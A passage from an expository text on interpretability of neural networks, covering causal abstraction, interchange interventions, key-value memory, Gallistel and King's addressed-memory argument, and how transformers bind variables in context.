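| Input $(1,1,0,0)$ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, agree | yes | yes | agree |
| $(1,0,1,0)$ with the first pair swapped in | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, disagree | yes | no | disagree |

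Changing $B_1$ from "no" to "yes" in the program gives "disagree", and so does the swap in the network. Both of the original inputs give "agree", so the network can't be repeating the answer for one of them. The program and the network also match on every other swap of this kind. If $a$ and $b$ are binary digits, the output is 0 exactly when they are equal.

The program that pairs $x_1$ with $x_3$ fails the test. All four hidden values are 0 on both $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, but $x_1 = x_3$ is true of the first input and false of the second, so no mapping, however complicated, can recover that variable from the hidden layer.

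The successful match is also limited, because the network implements the program on binary digits but not on all whole numbers. On the input $(3,0,1,0)$, neither pair is equal, so the program outputs "agree". The network has $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, so it outputs 2, which means "disagree".

### Variables that don't line up with neurons

The example is unusually simple because each variable has its own hidden units. Suppose a later layer stored $u = a + b$ and $v = b - a$ instead of $a$ and $b$, with $|v|$ as the output. Then no set of units would correspond to $B_1$. On $(1,0,1,0)$, $u$ is 2 and $v$ is 0. Replacing $v$ alone with its value on $(1,1,0,0)$ leaves it at 0, so the output stays "agree" when it should be "disagree". We can get the correct output by recovering $a = (u - v)/2$ and $b = (u + v)/2$, setting $a$ to 0, and converting back, which makes $u$ and $v$ both 1. Apart from scale,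 the conversion is a rotation by 45 degrees.

Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a "translation", an invertible change of variables, before grouping the network's parts. On their definition, a network implements a program if the program is a causal abstraction of the network after some translation from a suitable class. They cite a 2024 experiment on a network that compared two pairs of objects. The experimenters could match the two-comparison program to the network only after rotating a hidden layer, not to groups of neurons directly. Their method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find the rotation. They scored the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the program predicts.

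Whether a network implements a program depends on which translations between their states count as suitable. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two internal parts. One checks whether $x_1 = x_2$ but has no connection to the output. The other works out the whole answer from all four inputs and passes it to the output. Someone can still calculate $B_2$ by comparing the two parts' results, so the circuit's states translate into the program's. But to set $B_1$ to "yes", an experimenter would have to replace the rule inside the second part with one that uses only $x_3$ and $x_4$. Most people would hesitate to say that this circuit implements the two-comparison program, although it does under a loose enough definition.

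### When the mapping does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translations between network states and program states are unrestricted, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any program for that task. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are no more numerous than the whole numbers, which is true of text. It also assumes that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and has, for each possible output, some state that leads to it. Finally, the network must be large enough for the program's steps to fit into it in order.

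The proof works much like Putnam's argument. If a layer keeps all inputs distinct, an arbitrary mapping can identify the input from the hidden state, look up the values the program's variables would take, and then pick a hidden state that produces the required output. The theorem does not apply to the small network above because its hidden layer merges $(1,1,1,1)$ with $(0,0,1,1)$. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding, so this exception would not apply to it.

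They also trained such mappings, using reversible neural networks as the translations. In one task, a language model reads a sentence about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to supply the recipient's name. The candidate program has a single internal variable, which records the order of the names. The researchers used models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the larger ones learned the task. Yet the mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models of every size with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the mappings must have supplied the computation themselves.

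Geiger and colleagues point out that some of the mappings the theorem guarantees were hard to learn. For one program that compares pairs of objects by first copying the first object, accuracy stayed near 50%, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that the mapping was too small. Two other programs for the same task were nearly perfect in every layer, so the difficulty of learning mappings gives only limited protection against the problem the theorem raises.

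One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. On the name task, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. There is also reason to expect linear storage in a transformer, because each attention head reads the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix and so can pick out a linearly stored quantity in one step. But the restriction could miss variables that are stored non-linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, for example, sometimes store several symbols along the same direction at different magnitudes, which no rotation can separate. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but as Sutter and colleagues note, a method that assumes linear storage can't show that storage is linear. Sutter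 and colleagues' linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so even linear mappings may have learned part of the task.

The other reply is to test whether the match between program and network holds for new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear mapping on names that weren't in its training data, it failed. It had learned facts about particular names, which an explanation of how the model handles names in general shouldn't need. Geiger and colleagues think that holding for new inputs separates a good explanation from a mere implementation. They accept that an unrestricted translation gives control over the network, because every change to the program has some counterpart in the network. But researchers nearly always want to predict what a system will do next. For example, if a child really compares two pairs by checking each pair for sameness,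 we can expect the child to succeed with up and down arrows as well as with faces. They cite an experiment in which variables found through linear mappings helped to predict whether a language model would handle changes to a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

The two replies work best together, since a linear mapping can still overfit and a flexible one can still generalize to inputs much like those it was trained on. Anyone who claims that a network implements a program should therefore name the program's variables, the parts of the network that carry them, the kinds of mapping allowed and the range of inputs the claim covers. The claim passes if interchange interventions have the predicted effects on inputs that were not used to find the mapping. Running the same search on an untrained network, where it should fail, is a useful further check.

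The place of the swap matters as much as the result. For the program `b = 8`, `q = b`, `print q`, replacing the state at the first 8 with one from a run where b is 5 would probably change the output to 5 in any network that looks at the digits. It is more revealing to swap the state at the place where the text sets q equal to b. If the network follows the assignments and has copied the 8 there, the output should change to 5. If it simply favours any digit in the text, the output should stay at 8. (Researchers have done experiments of this kind on variable binding in trained transformers.)

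Few real networks will match a program on every swap. Strictly speaking, a network with one exception implements a slightly different program that includes the exception. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler program may still explain more, and that we need it to speak of errors. For an internal state to represent a property, they require that the state carry information about the property, that the system use this information, and that the state can be wrong. The 6502's brightness-tuned transistors carried information about brightness, but the chip apparently didn't use it. A state that is taken to mean "these two are the same" can be wrong only if we keep that meaning fixed when the network makes a mistake.

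### Several explanations for one network

More than one program can pass the same fair test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search almost exhaustively. They first found 85 circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest removed. They could interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then took two programs for XOR and looked for places in the network where either one passed every interchange intervention. They found 159, including some for each program.

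Chalmers considered it ordinary for one system to implement several computations, since a computer can run two programs at once. These explanations are harder to reconcile because they concern the same behaviour at the same level of detail, and many of them differ on which intermediate steps the network takes.

The circuit counts probably exaggerate the problem. Removing the rest of a network shows that a subset can do the job alone, not that the whole network relies on it, and a network with spare neurons may contain many such subsets. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so few cases could rule out an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of logic gates each network was trained on from one to four, the number of explanations fell. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two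 neurons to five. The last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues consider requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, which would rule out many circuits that merely could perform the computation. They also point out that several explanations may serve equally well if the aim is only to predict or control the network. Testing a wider range of inputs can help to choose between explanations. The two programs for comparing pairs always give the same answer on binary digits, but on $(0,1,0,2)$ the one that pairs $x_1$ with $x_2$ gives "agree" and the one that pairs $x_1$ with $x_3$ gives "disagree".

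If one network has many valid explanations, comparing one of them with a single explanation of another network tells us little. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes comparing families of networks instead. It defines two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other. This definition also needs a limit on which mappings between networks and explanations are allowed. Without one, almost every network implements almost every explanation, and the comparison is uninformative.

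The Congruity test compares two networks without requiring anyone to know the explanation of either one. It makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour in question, then measures how well a linear mapping converts one network's internal vectors into another's. The score is near 0 if a network is consistently closer to its own variants than to the other network, and near 1 if there is no consistent difference.

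Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting. They coded these as transformers in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and produced 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged only 0.01, so the score seems to reflect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

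They then tested the task of supplying the recipient's name, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A Pythia model with 160 million weights matched one with 2.8 billion, which suggests that researchers could study the small model to learn how the large one does this task. There were some puzzling exceptions, such as a raised score between the 160-million-weight Pythia and the medium-sized GPT-2. Researchers also need to know which components are irrelevant before they can make the variants, and for these language models Sun and Toneva took that information from the earlier circuit studies.

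## Addressed memory and the argument that thought requires it

A researcher can use interchange interventions to look for an addressed memory in a network only after defining what would count as one. The main memory of an ordinary computer has several properties that other memories may have only in part:

- separate storage: the cells hold items and other parts of the machine process them, so the adder works in the same way whatever the cells contain;
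- arbitrary addresses: an item's address has nothing to do with its content;
- exact return: a program reads back exactly what it wrote;
- overwriting: a new item replaces the old one and leaves the other cells alone;
- pointers: an address is a number, so one cell can hold the address of another.

In the earlier example of a compiled program, b was in cell 20 and q was in cell 21. Suppose cell 30 holds the number 20, and an instruction copies the contents of the cell whose address is in cell 30. The instruction copies b. If the number in cell 30 changes to 21, the same instruction copies q.

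Location addressing retrieves an item by its position, as a computer's main memory does. Content addressing retrieves an item from a cue that resembles part of its content, as when a few notes bring back a whole tune. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, describe a family of memory systems that includes both. Each item has a key, which is used to find it, and a value, which is its content. A query selects items according to how well it matches their keys. The memory is purely content-addressed if the keys are the same as the values, and behaves roughly like a computer's main memory if the keys are random.

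### When keys overlap

Teuvo Kohonen described one of the earliest key-value memories, the correlation matrix memory, in 1972. It keeps all its items in a single matrix of connection strengths, $M$, which starts at zero. To store a value $v$ under a key $k$, the memory adds $vk^{T}$ to the matrix, which strengthens the connection between every active key unit and every active value unit. To read the memory, we multiply the matrix by a query $q$. With two items stored, this gives

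$$M = v_1k_1^{T} + v_2k_2^{T}, \qquad Mq = (k_1\cdot q)\,v_1 + (k_2\cdot q)\,v_2$$

Suppose both keys have length 1. If they are orthogonal, meaning their dot product is 0, the query $k_1$ returns exactly $v_1$. If their dot product is 0.6, the same query returns $v_1 + 0.6v_2$.

For example, let the memory hold `b = 8` and `c = 3`. If the key for b is $(1, 0)$ and the key for c is $(0, 1)$, then $M$ is $(8, 3)$ and reading b gives 8. If the key for c is $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, $M$ is $(9.8, 2.4)$ and reading b gives 9.8.

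Storing a new value for b doesn't erase the old one. With orthogonal keys, if `b = 5` is added to a memory that already holds `b = 8`, the memory returns 13 for b. A network can avoid this by reading the old value and adding only the difference, −3. But if the keys for b and c overlap, this correction also changes what the memory returns for c.

A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 orthogonal keys, but many more that are nearly orthogonal. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer parts, notes that the number of nearly orthogonal keys can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The small overlaps between these keys still add up as the memory fills.

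Blending can be useful, since an animal that finds an unfamiliar tray of food might do well to average what it knows about similar trays. Gershman and colleagues also point out that a memory that always returns the single best match is fragile, because a little noise in the query can make it return the wrong item.

### Looking up a position with attention

An attention head in a transformer reads earlier text in much the same way. Gershman and colleagues show that attention without the softmax step is equivalent to a correlation matrix memory, since both add up values weighted by how well each key matches the query. Adding softmax can remove nearly all of this blending of values.

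This makes it possible to use attention for location addressing. *The Transformer Cookbook* describes a method that it credits to Barceló and colleagues. Each position $j$ has the key $(2j, -j^2)$, and a head that needs the item at position $i$ uses the query $(i, 1)$. The score, leaving out the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$, is then

$$2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2$$

which is highest when $j = i$. If $i$ is 3, the scores at positions 2, 3 and 4 are 8, 9 and 8. Position 3 wins, but not by enough. Suppose these are the only positions, and that they hold the values 2, 8 and 3. The head should return 8:

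| Scores | Share of position 2 | Share of position 3 | Share of position 4 | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 8 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 5.67 |
| 80, 90, 80 | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 7.9995 |

Multiplying the scores by 10, which a network can do with larger query weights, turns a blurred lookup into a nearly exact one. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) prove that a long text doesn't bring back the blur, even though thousands of other positions each take a small share of the attention. If the scores are multiplied by $\gamma$ and no value is larger than $v_{\max}$, the error is at most $4e^{-\gamma}v_{\max}$, whatever the length of the text. For the example above, this gives a limit of about 0.0015.

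Computers round very small numbers to zero, so a large enough multiplier makes the lookup exact. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) uses a multiplier of 9,999. Its keys represent positions in binary, and the score is the number of matching digits. Binary keys also avoid the rounding errors that come with $j^2$, because 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can't represent every whole number above 16,777,216, the square of 4,096. The method that uses $j^2$ therefore starts to lose exactness just after position 4,096.

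A head can also follow pointers. If the item at position 3 is the number 8, a head in the next layer can use that number as its $i$ and fetch the item at position 8. True overwriting is impossible, because new tokens add entries and leave the old ones in place. But a head can give later positions a slightly higher score, so that if several entries have the same key, it reads the latest. People worked out the weights for all of these operations by hand. This shows that attention can perform them, but only experiments on trained transformers can establish what it learns.

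### Gallistel and King's argument

In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), the psychologist C. R. Gallistel and A. P. King argued that brains must contain an addressed memory. They also argued that this was a serious problem for connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. The argument has three premises:

1. Some animal behaviour requires stored values that the animal can use in new computations.
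2. Only an addressed read/write memory can provide such values at a reasonable cost.
3. Neural networks, as connectionists and most neuroscientists describe them, have no such memory.

Their evidence about behaviour comes mainly from insects and birds. A desert ant follows a winding path in search of food and then heads straight back to its nest, even without landmarks. It must therefore keep track of the direction and length of every stretch, which is known as dead reckoning. Western scrub jays hide thousands of food items. *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition?*, by Nagle, Stevensen and Ball, describes how the jays can avoid hidden food even when they learn that it is perishable only after hiding it. A jay can't have stored that fact when it hid the food, so it has to combine an old memory with new information.

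The philosopher Nicholas Shea explains the case for a read/write memory in *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*. He says a system without one can reflect the past only by changing its own state, so it needs a different state for every history that calls for a different response. With ten possible observations at each of twelve steps, there are a trillion histories, but a system that writes down its observations needs only twelve entries. Gallistel and King add that a computation with many inputs can be broken into steps with two inputs each, but not into steps with one. To work out how long ago it hid a worm, a jay must combine the present time with the time of hiding, so it must be able to fetch the stored time. They also point out that in some eighty years of practical computing, every useful machine had kept its memory separate from its processor.

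Connectionist networks usually store what they learn in their connections, which also do the processing. The networks can also hold information briefly by passing activity around a loop of neurons, but Gallistel and King argue that this is unreliable. If a signal keeps 99% of its strength on each trip and makes ten trips a second, only 37% is left after ten seconds, while an ant may need to retain information for the tens of minutes it is away from its nest.

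They concluded that brains must use a mechanism that neuroscientists have not yet found, probably involving molecules such as RNA. In *The physical basis of memory*, Gallistel (2021) criticizes neuroscientists for searching for memory within a framework that goes back to John Locke. Gallistel has also cited experiments in which a Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum, seemed to store the length of a time interval inside itself rather than in its connections. That would be an important discovery about where the brain stores information, but it wouldn't show that the brain uses addresses, because a cell that stores only one interval doesn't have to select it from among others.

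### Ants and jays without addresses

Dead reckoning does not require an addressed memory. An ant could keep two running totals, one for distance east and one for distance north, and update them as it walks. After it has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north, the totals are enough to work out that the nest is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. The ant never has to choose which memory cell to read, because each total is like the accumulator in the 1946 computer, which needs no address.

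Mole (2014), in *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, defends a network model that works in a similar way. Ulysses Bernardet and colleagues built it in 2008 with 5,151 neurons. It has a column of 100 memory cells for each of 36 compass directions. As the ant moves in one direction, each signal has a 5% chance of switching on each cell in that column, and the cells then stay on. The number of active cells records distance, and later stages combine the columns into a single direction. On the recorded paths of real ants, the model identified the direction of the starting point with an error of about 20 degrees, similar to the ants' own error. The record is less accurate than Mole's description suggests, because a column gradually runs out of cells to switch on. Ten signals would activate about 40 cells, but twenty would activate only about 64.

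A more serious difficulty is that real neurons keep firing in this way for tens of seconds at most. Mole suggests that a loop could preserve the pattern for longer. The loss that Gallistel and King calculated wouldn't build up, because each memory cell is either on or off, so a signal at 99% strength would still make the next cell fire at full strength. Mole does not simulate this modified version. He also accepts that the ant needs something like a read/write memory, and that more sophisticated kinds of thought may depend on an undiscovered mechanism.

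Jays are a harder case because they have many separate memories to choose from. Nagle and colleagues used a correlation matrix memory to link the features of food trays to the value of the food in them. They report that the model chose appropriate trays, but they had not yet extended it to jays that learn something new after hiding the food. That case matters most for Gallistel and King's argument.

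A second matrix might handle it. The features of a tray would retrieve "worm" from the first matrix, and "worm" would then retrieve "edible" from the second. If the jay learned that worms had gone bad, one change to the second matrix would affect its choice at every tray with worms. A stored value would enter a new computation, as Gallistel and King require, but the keys would be descriptions of things rather than arbitrary addresses. In *A Memory-Augmented Reinforcement Learning Model of Food Caching Behaviour in Birds*, Brea and Gerstner also use an associative memory, together with variables for hunger, and propose how neurons could implement their model.

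The behaviour of ants and jays is therefore good evidence that these animals can retrieve what they have stored in memory and use it in new ways, but much weaker evidence that the memory has arbitrary addresses or returns exactly what was stored.

### What neural networks can store

Some neural networks can have a read/write memory. If two neuron-like units each suppress the other, whichever is on keeps the other off, and together they store one bit. A digital computer consists of similar switches, so it can count as a special kind of neural network. Gallistel and King themselves mention that circulating activity or connection strengths might provide a read/write memory. Their objection is best understood as a claim that such a memory would require too many resources or be too unreliable for a brain.

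Researchers can also give a network a separate memory. In 2016 a team at DeepMind presented the differentiable neural computer, a network that learns to read from and write to an external matrix. *Revisiting Gallistel's conjecture* (2016), a post on a linguistics blog, calls this a welcome admission that neural networks are bad at storing information. A reader replied that DeepMind had probably just chosen the design that worked best. Either way, the success of a network with an external memory doesn't prove that other networks need one.

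The transformer makes the third premise harder to defend, at least for artificial networks. It keeps an entry for each earlier token and can read all of them with the same weights. Shea uses GPT-3 as an example of a system that handles long inputs by devoting processing machinery to the many possible sequences. But if attention looks up entries as in the example with positions 2, 3 and 4, the network needs one more entry for each token rather than separate machinery for every history.

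### Keys and values in the brain

Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain has a key-value memory of its own. They suggest that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain important for remembering events, stores the keys, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the values. The keys would make similar memories easy to tell apart, and the values would preserve their content.

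Some of the most striking evidence offered for addressed memory comes from birds that hide food. Researchers recording from the hippocampus found distinct patterns of activity for more than 100 caches, and the patterns reappeared when the birds retrieved the food. Even caches at the same location had different patterns, so the patterns can't simply describe places. This makes them somewhat similar to arbitrary addresses.

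Rats that have received a shock in one cage freeze only in that cage the next day, but a week later they also freeze in a different cage. After a brief return to the original cage, they again freeze only there, unless the hippocampus is damaged. Gershman and colleagues interpret the return as a cue that activates the right key. They also cite experiments in which people could tell whether they knew the answer to a trivia question faster than they could give it. We would expect this if people can match a query to a key before they retrieve the value.

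A simulation illustrates how a memory might survive but be inaccessible. The researchers trained a small network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and then T-shirts from trousers. After the second task, its accuracy on the digits fell from about 99% to about 9%. The network's weights are the sum of their starting values and one term for each training step, with the input as the key and the error signal as the value. When the researchers amplified the terms from the digit training, the network could recognize digits again without further training. They needed a list of the terms to do this, because the weights contain only the total, and the part that came from the digits can't be identified from the total alone.

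Gershman and colleagues call the connections between key-value memory and the brain speculative. If those connections hold, Gallistel and King were correct that the brain separates the means of finding a memory from its content. But the brain would correct errors in a noisy cue by selecting a key similar to it, whereas a computer treats an address that is off by one as a different address.

### A dilemma about structured thought

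Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different objection to connectionism in 1988, about the structure of thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a feature of thought they called systematicity. This is easy to explain if the mind is a classical machine, meaning one that applies rules to symbols, because such a machine builds both thoughts from the same symbols.

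Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionists face a dilemma. If a network's representations have no parts that it can recombine, nothing explains why the two abilities go together, and training could produce one without the other. If the representations do have such parts, and the network processes them according to how the parts fit together, then the network merely implements a classical machine. The classical theory would then explain the thinking, and the network would explain only how the brain carries it out.

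Paul Smolensky replied with a scheme that closely resembles a correlation matrix memory. Let $j$ and $m$ be vectors for John and Mary, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be orthogonal unit vectors for the roles of the one who loves and the one who is loved. The two thoughts are then

$$jr_1^{T} + mr_2^{T} \qquad \text{and} \qquad mr_1^{T} + jr_2^{T}$$

Multiplying the first matrix by $r_1$ gives John, and multiplying the second by $r_1$ gives Mary. A network that can do this for one thought can do it for the other, although no group of units is reserved for either person.

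Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that "John" isn't physically present in such a matrix the way a word is present in a sentence, so it can't cause what the network does next. An interchange intervention can test this. If replacing $jr_1^{T}$ with the corresponding term for another person changes the network's answer in the right way, then that component has an effect, even though it is spread across many units. Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that nothing about neural networks guarantees that they will use such a scheme. That is true, but a programmer could also write a classical program that handles "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John".

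David Chalmers argued in 1993 that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument proves too much. If it ruled out structured representations in every network, it would also rule them out in networks that implement classical machines, and they accepted that such networks are possible. Chalmers also trained a network to turn an encoded active sentence directly into an encoded passive one. The network didn't first extract the individual words, as a classical program would, so it seemed to process structure without implementing a classical machine.

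The dilemma challenged connectionism as a theory of the mind. It is less of a threat to people who study trained networks, because a network that implements a classical machine has symbols and rules for them to find.

### Content-specific computation

Shea argues that how a system processes its representations matters as much as how it structures them. A step is content-specific if it gives good results only because of what its particular input and output represent. For example, an image classifier learns to go from certain shapes and colours to the label "train", but this doesn't help it determine which shapes and colours should lead to "cherry".

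A non-content-specific step applies the same procedure to different contents. From "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow", we can infer that Abe flies, and the same inference works for robins. People can take both content-specific and non-content-specific steps. Someone might go from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" out of habit, or infer it from the general premise that dogs bark.

Non-content-specific computation is broader than variable binding, the link between a name such as b and its value. The inference about Abe is an example, though it involves particular things and contains no variable. A system also does this kind of computation when it compares its present situation with each of its memories using the same measure of similarity.

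A separate memory isn't enough to make a computation general. Shea points out that some recurrent networks retain earlier inputs but use them as one more input to a content-specific response. General procedures can also require a lot of computation. A system that compares a new situation with every stored memory must make more comparisons as its memory grows, whereas a trained response is quick but may take a lot of training.

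For programs like `b = 8`, `q = b`, `print q`, a network might learn ten separate responses, one for each digit, or it might learn to copy whatever token follows the first equals sign. Both methods give the same output for every digit, but only copying would still work if the program set `b` equal to a word that the network had never seen in that position.

Using the same weights everywhere doesn't make a step general, either. An image network may apply one set of weights to every part of a picture and still respond to different patterns of edges in unrelated ways. Shea considers most steps between the layers of ordinary deep networks to be content-specific, but treats this as an empirical question. Researchers have found possible exceptions in some transformers, where components attend to the object of a sentence largely regardless of which word it is.

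## How trained transformers store and retrieve information

Suppose a language model reads a letter in which Alice mentions living in France, and then has to name the capital of Alice's country. The model gets the link between Alice and France from the letter and holds it in its activations. It learned the link between France and Paris during training and stores it in its weights. A stored-program computer could keep both links in one memory and read them with the same instruction. A transformer stores and retrieves the two links in different ways, and researchers understand how it looks up information in the text much better than how it looks up information in its weights.

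### A transformer that learned to follow variables

People can build exact lookups into attention by hand, but training may produce something else. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a model on programs much like `b = 8`, `q = b`, `print q`. Each program has 17 lines. The first 16 set a letter equal to a digit or to another letter, and the model must give the value of the letter named in the last. Finding that value takes between one and four steps. With `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, finding z takes three. The remaining lines are distractors, some of which branch off from the chain leading to the answer. Wu and colleagues made long chains common because models in their early trials had learned shortcuts when chains were short or distractors few.

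The model had 12 layers with 8 attention heads each and 37.8 million weights, and it saw no other text or code. Up to training step 800, it was right about 12% of the time, having learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56%. At this stage the model mostly gave the number on the first line, or the one on the second line if there was one. This works fairly well because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. Accuracy began to rise again after about step 14,000 and ended above 99.9% on programs the model hadn't seen. Five more runs from different random starting weights followed the same pattern.

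To find out how the final model works, Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions, which replace activations with those from a program whose chain began with a different digit. In the chain from 8 to z, the value appeared first at the 8, then in later layers at the b in `q = b`, then at the q in `z = q`, and finally on the last line. This is what we would expect from a network that follows the assignments.

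A few attention heads move most of the information. Head 5 in layer 6 handles most of the first step, with head 7 in layer 7 contributing some. Head 2 in layer 7, head 3 in layer 8 and head 4 in layer 9 handle most of the next two steps, and three heads in layer 11 move the digit to the output. Head 3 in layer 8 takes part in two steps, so the model seems to represent values in a similar form throughout the chain.

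Names and values also occupy different directions within the residual stream. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that best predicted the digit on a line and 26 that best predicted the letter on its left. Swapping only the digit directions had the predicted effect 92.17% of the time, compared with 87.08% for swapping only the letter directions.

When the answer is on the first line, the trained model often still uses its early shortcut, sending that number to the end of the program in the first layer without following the chain. The shortcut depends on the length of the training programs. Accuracy on first-line answers drops sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, while answers from later lines remain reliable in programs of 2 to 25 lines.

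Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses its residual stream as an addressable memory. Compared with a computer's main memory, the result is mixed:

| Property | Evidence from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Separate storage | Partial. The same heads move any digit for any letter, but the vectors that hold values also carry the rest of the computation. |
| Arbitrary addresses | Good. A letter has no connection with the digit it stands for. |
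| Exact return | Good, although with only ten possible answers a slightly blurred value would still give the right one. |
| Overwriting | None. The programs that Wu and colleagues print give each letter only one value. |
| Pointers | Partial. The model follows chains of names, but apparently by copying the value forward from line to line. |

"Addressable" here applies to positions in the text and directions in a vector, but not to the contributions of individual layers. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that the residual stream is a running sum, so layer 30 can't read layer 3's output separately from the other layers' outputs. Newer designs let later layers attend to the individual outputs of earlier ones.

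Wu and colleagues also tried to read the values of all the variables from a single vector at the end of each line. Even the best layer gave the right value for only 31% of the assigned variables, and they infer that the model tracks only what the question requires. That can't be quite right, because the model processes `q = b` before it reaches the question and can't change that position later, so what it computes there can't depend on whether q matters. More likely, the table of variables is spread over the lines and no single vector contains it, just as no single cell of a computer's memory contains all the others.

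Part of the mechanism is still unknown. In chains of four steps, the swaps no longer show where the value is after the second step. The model also solves chains of up to 13 steps, provided the answer isn't on the first two lines, but it has too few layers to solve the longest ones by moving the value one step per layer.

### Labels, positions and pointers in language models

A network trained only on assignments may have little in common with a model trained on much of the internet. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), an early study of ordinary language models, found that when a text pairs Alice with one city and Bob with another, the model adds matching vectors to the activations for Alice and her city, and a different matching pair to those for Bob and his. These vectors, which the paper calls binding IDs, work as labels. They differ from memory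 addresses in that a vector halfway between two valid labels is often valid too, and the model has trouble telling nearby labels apart.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model uses such labels. In one of their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, first beer and then coffee, and the right answer to the question is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, and its right answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. Prakash and colleagues copied activations at the last token of the second story into the model's run on the first. In Llama-3-70B, copying them from a layer after 56 made the model answer "tea". Copying them from layers 34 to 52 made it answer "beer", which is right for neither story. The activations in those layers must therefore carry something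 like "the first drink", which the model then applies to the story it is reading.

Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The model puts one copy of a label next to information it may need later, as an address, and another copy where the question arises, as a pointer. Attention matches the two and fetches the information. The model does this twice to answer the question, first using the character and the container to find the drink's order label, then using that label to find the drink itself. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

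With two characters, the labels only have to separate "first" from "second". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found that order alone was no longer enough. One of their examples reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. They copied in the state of the last token from a run on "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. Each possible mechanism predicts a different answer:

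| Mechanism | What the copied state would carry | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

The models used the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Position almost alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of a list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) reports the same weakness in the middle for Gemma-2-2B. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more precise. A model combining all three mechanisms predicted the network's answers with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a model using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every group as equally likely.

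The model needs a pointer because information in a transformer flows only from left to right. To answer "Who loves tea?", it can't search for a copy of "tea" stored at "Tim", because "Tim" comes before "tea" in the text. It has to obtain a pointer to "Tim" at a later position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by copying in a pointer to "cod" when the text did not contain that word. The model did not answer "cod", so they had copied a pointer rather than the word itself. When they made the same swap one layer later, the model did answer "cod".

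Language models use both location addressing and content addressing, and the location addressing is less precise. In a computer, by contrast, an address is exact, and a search by content takes extra work. The balance between the two in a language model depends on training. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text relied on position for a retrieval task, while models also trained on images matched content, even when the input was text. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found the order signal and the lexical signal in separate parts of the space where the model compares queries with keys.

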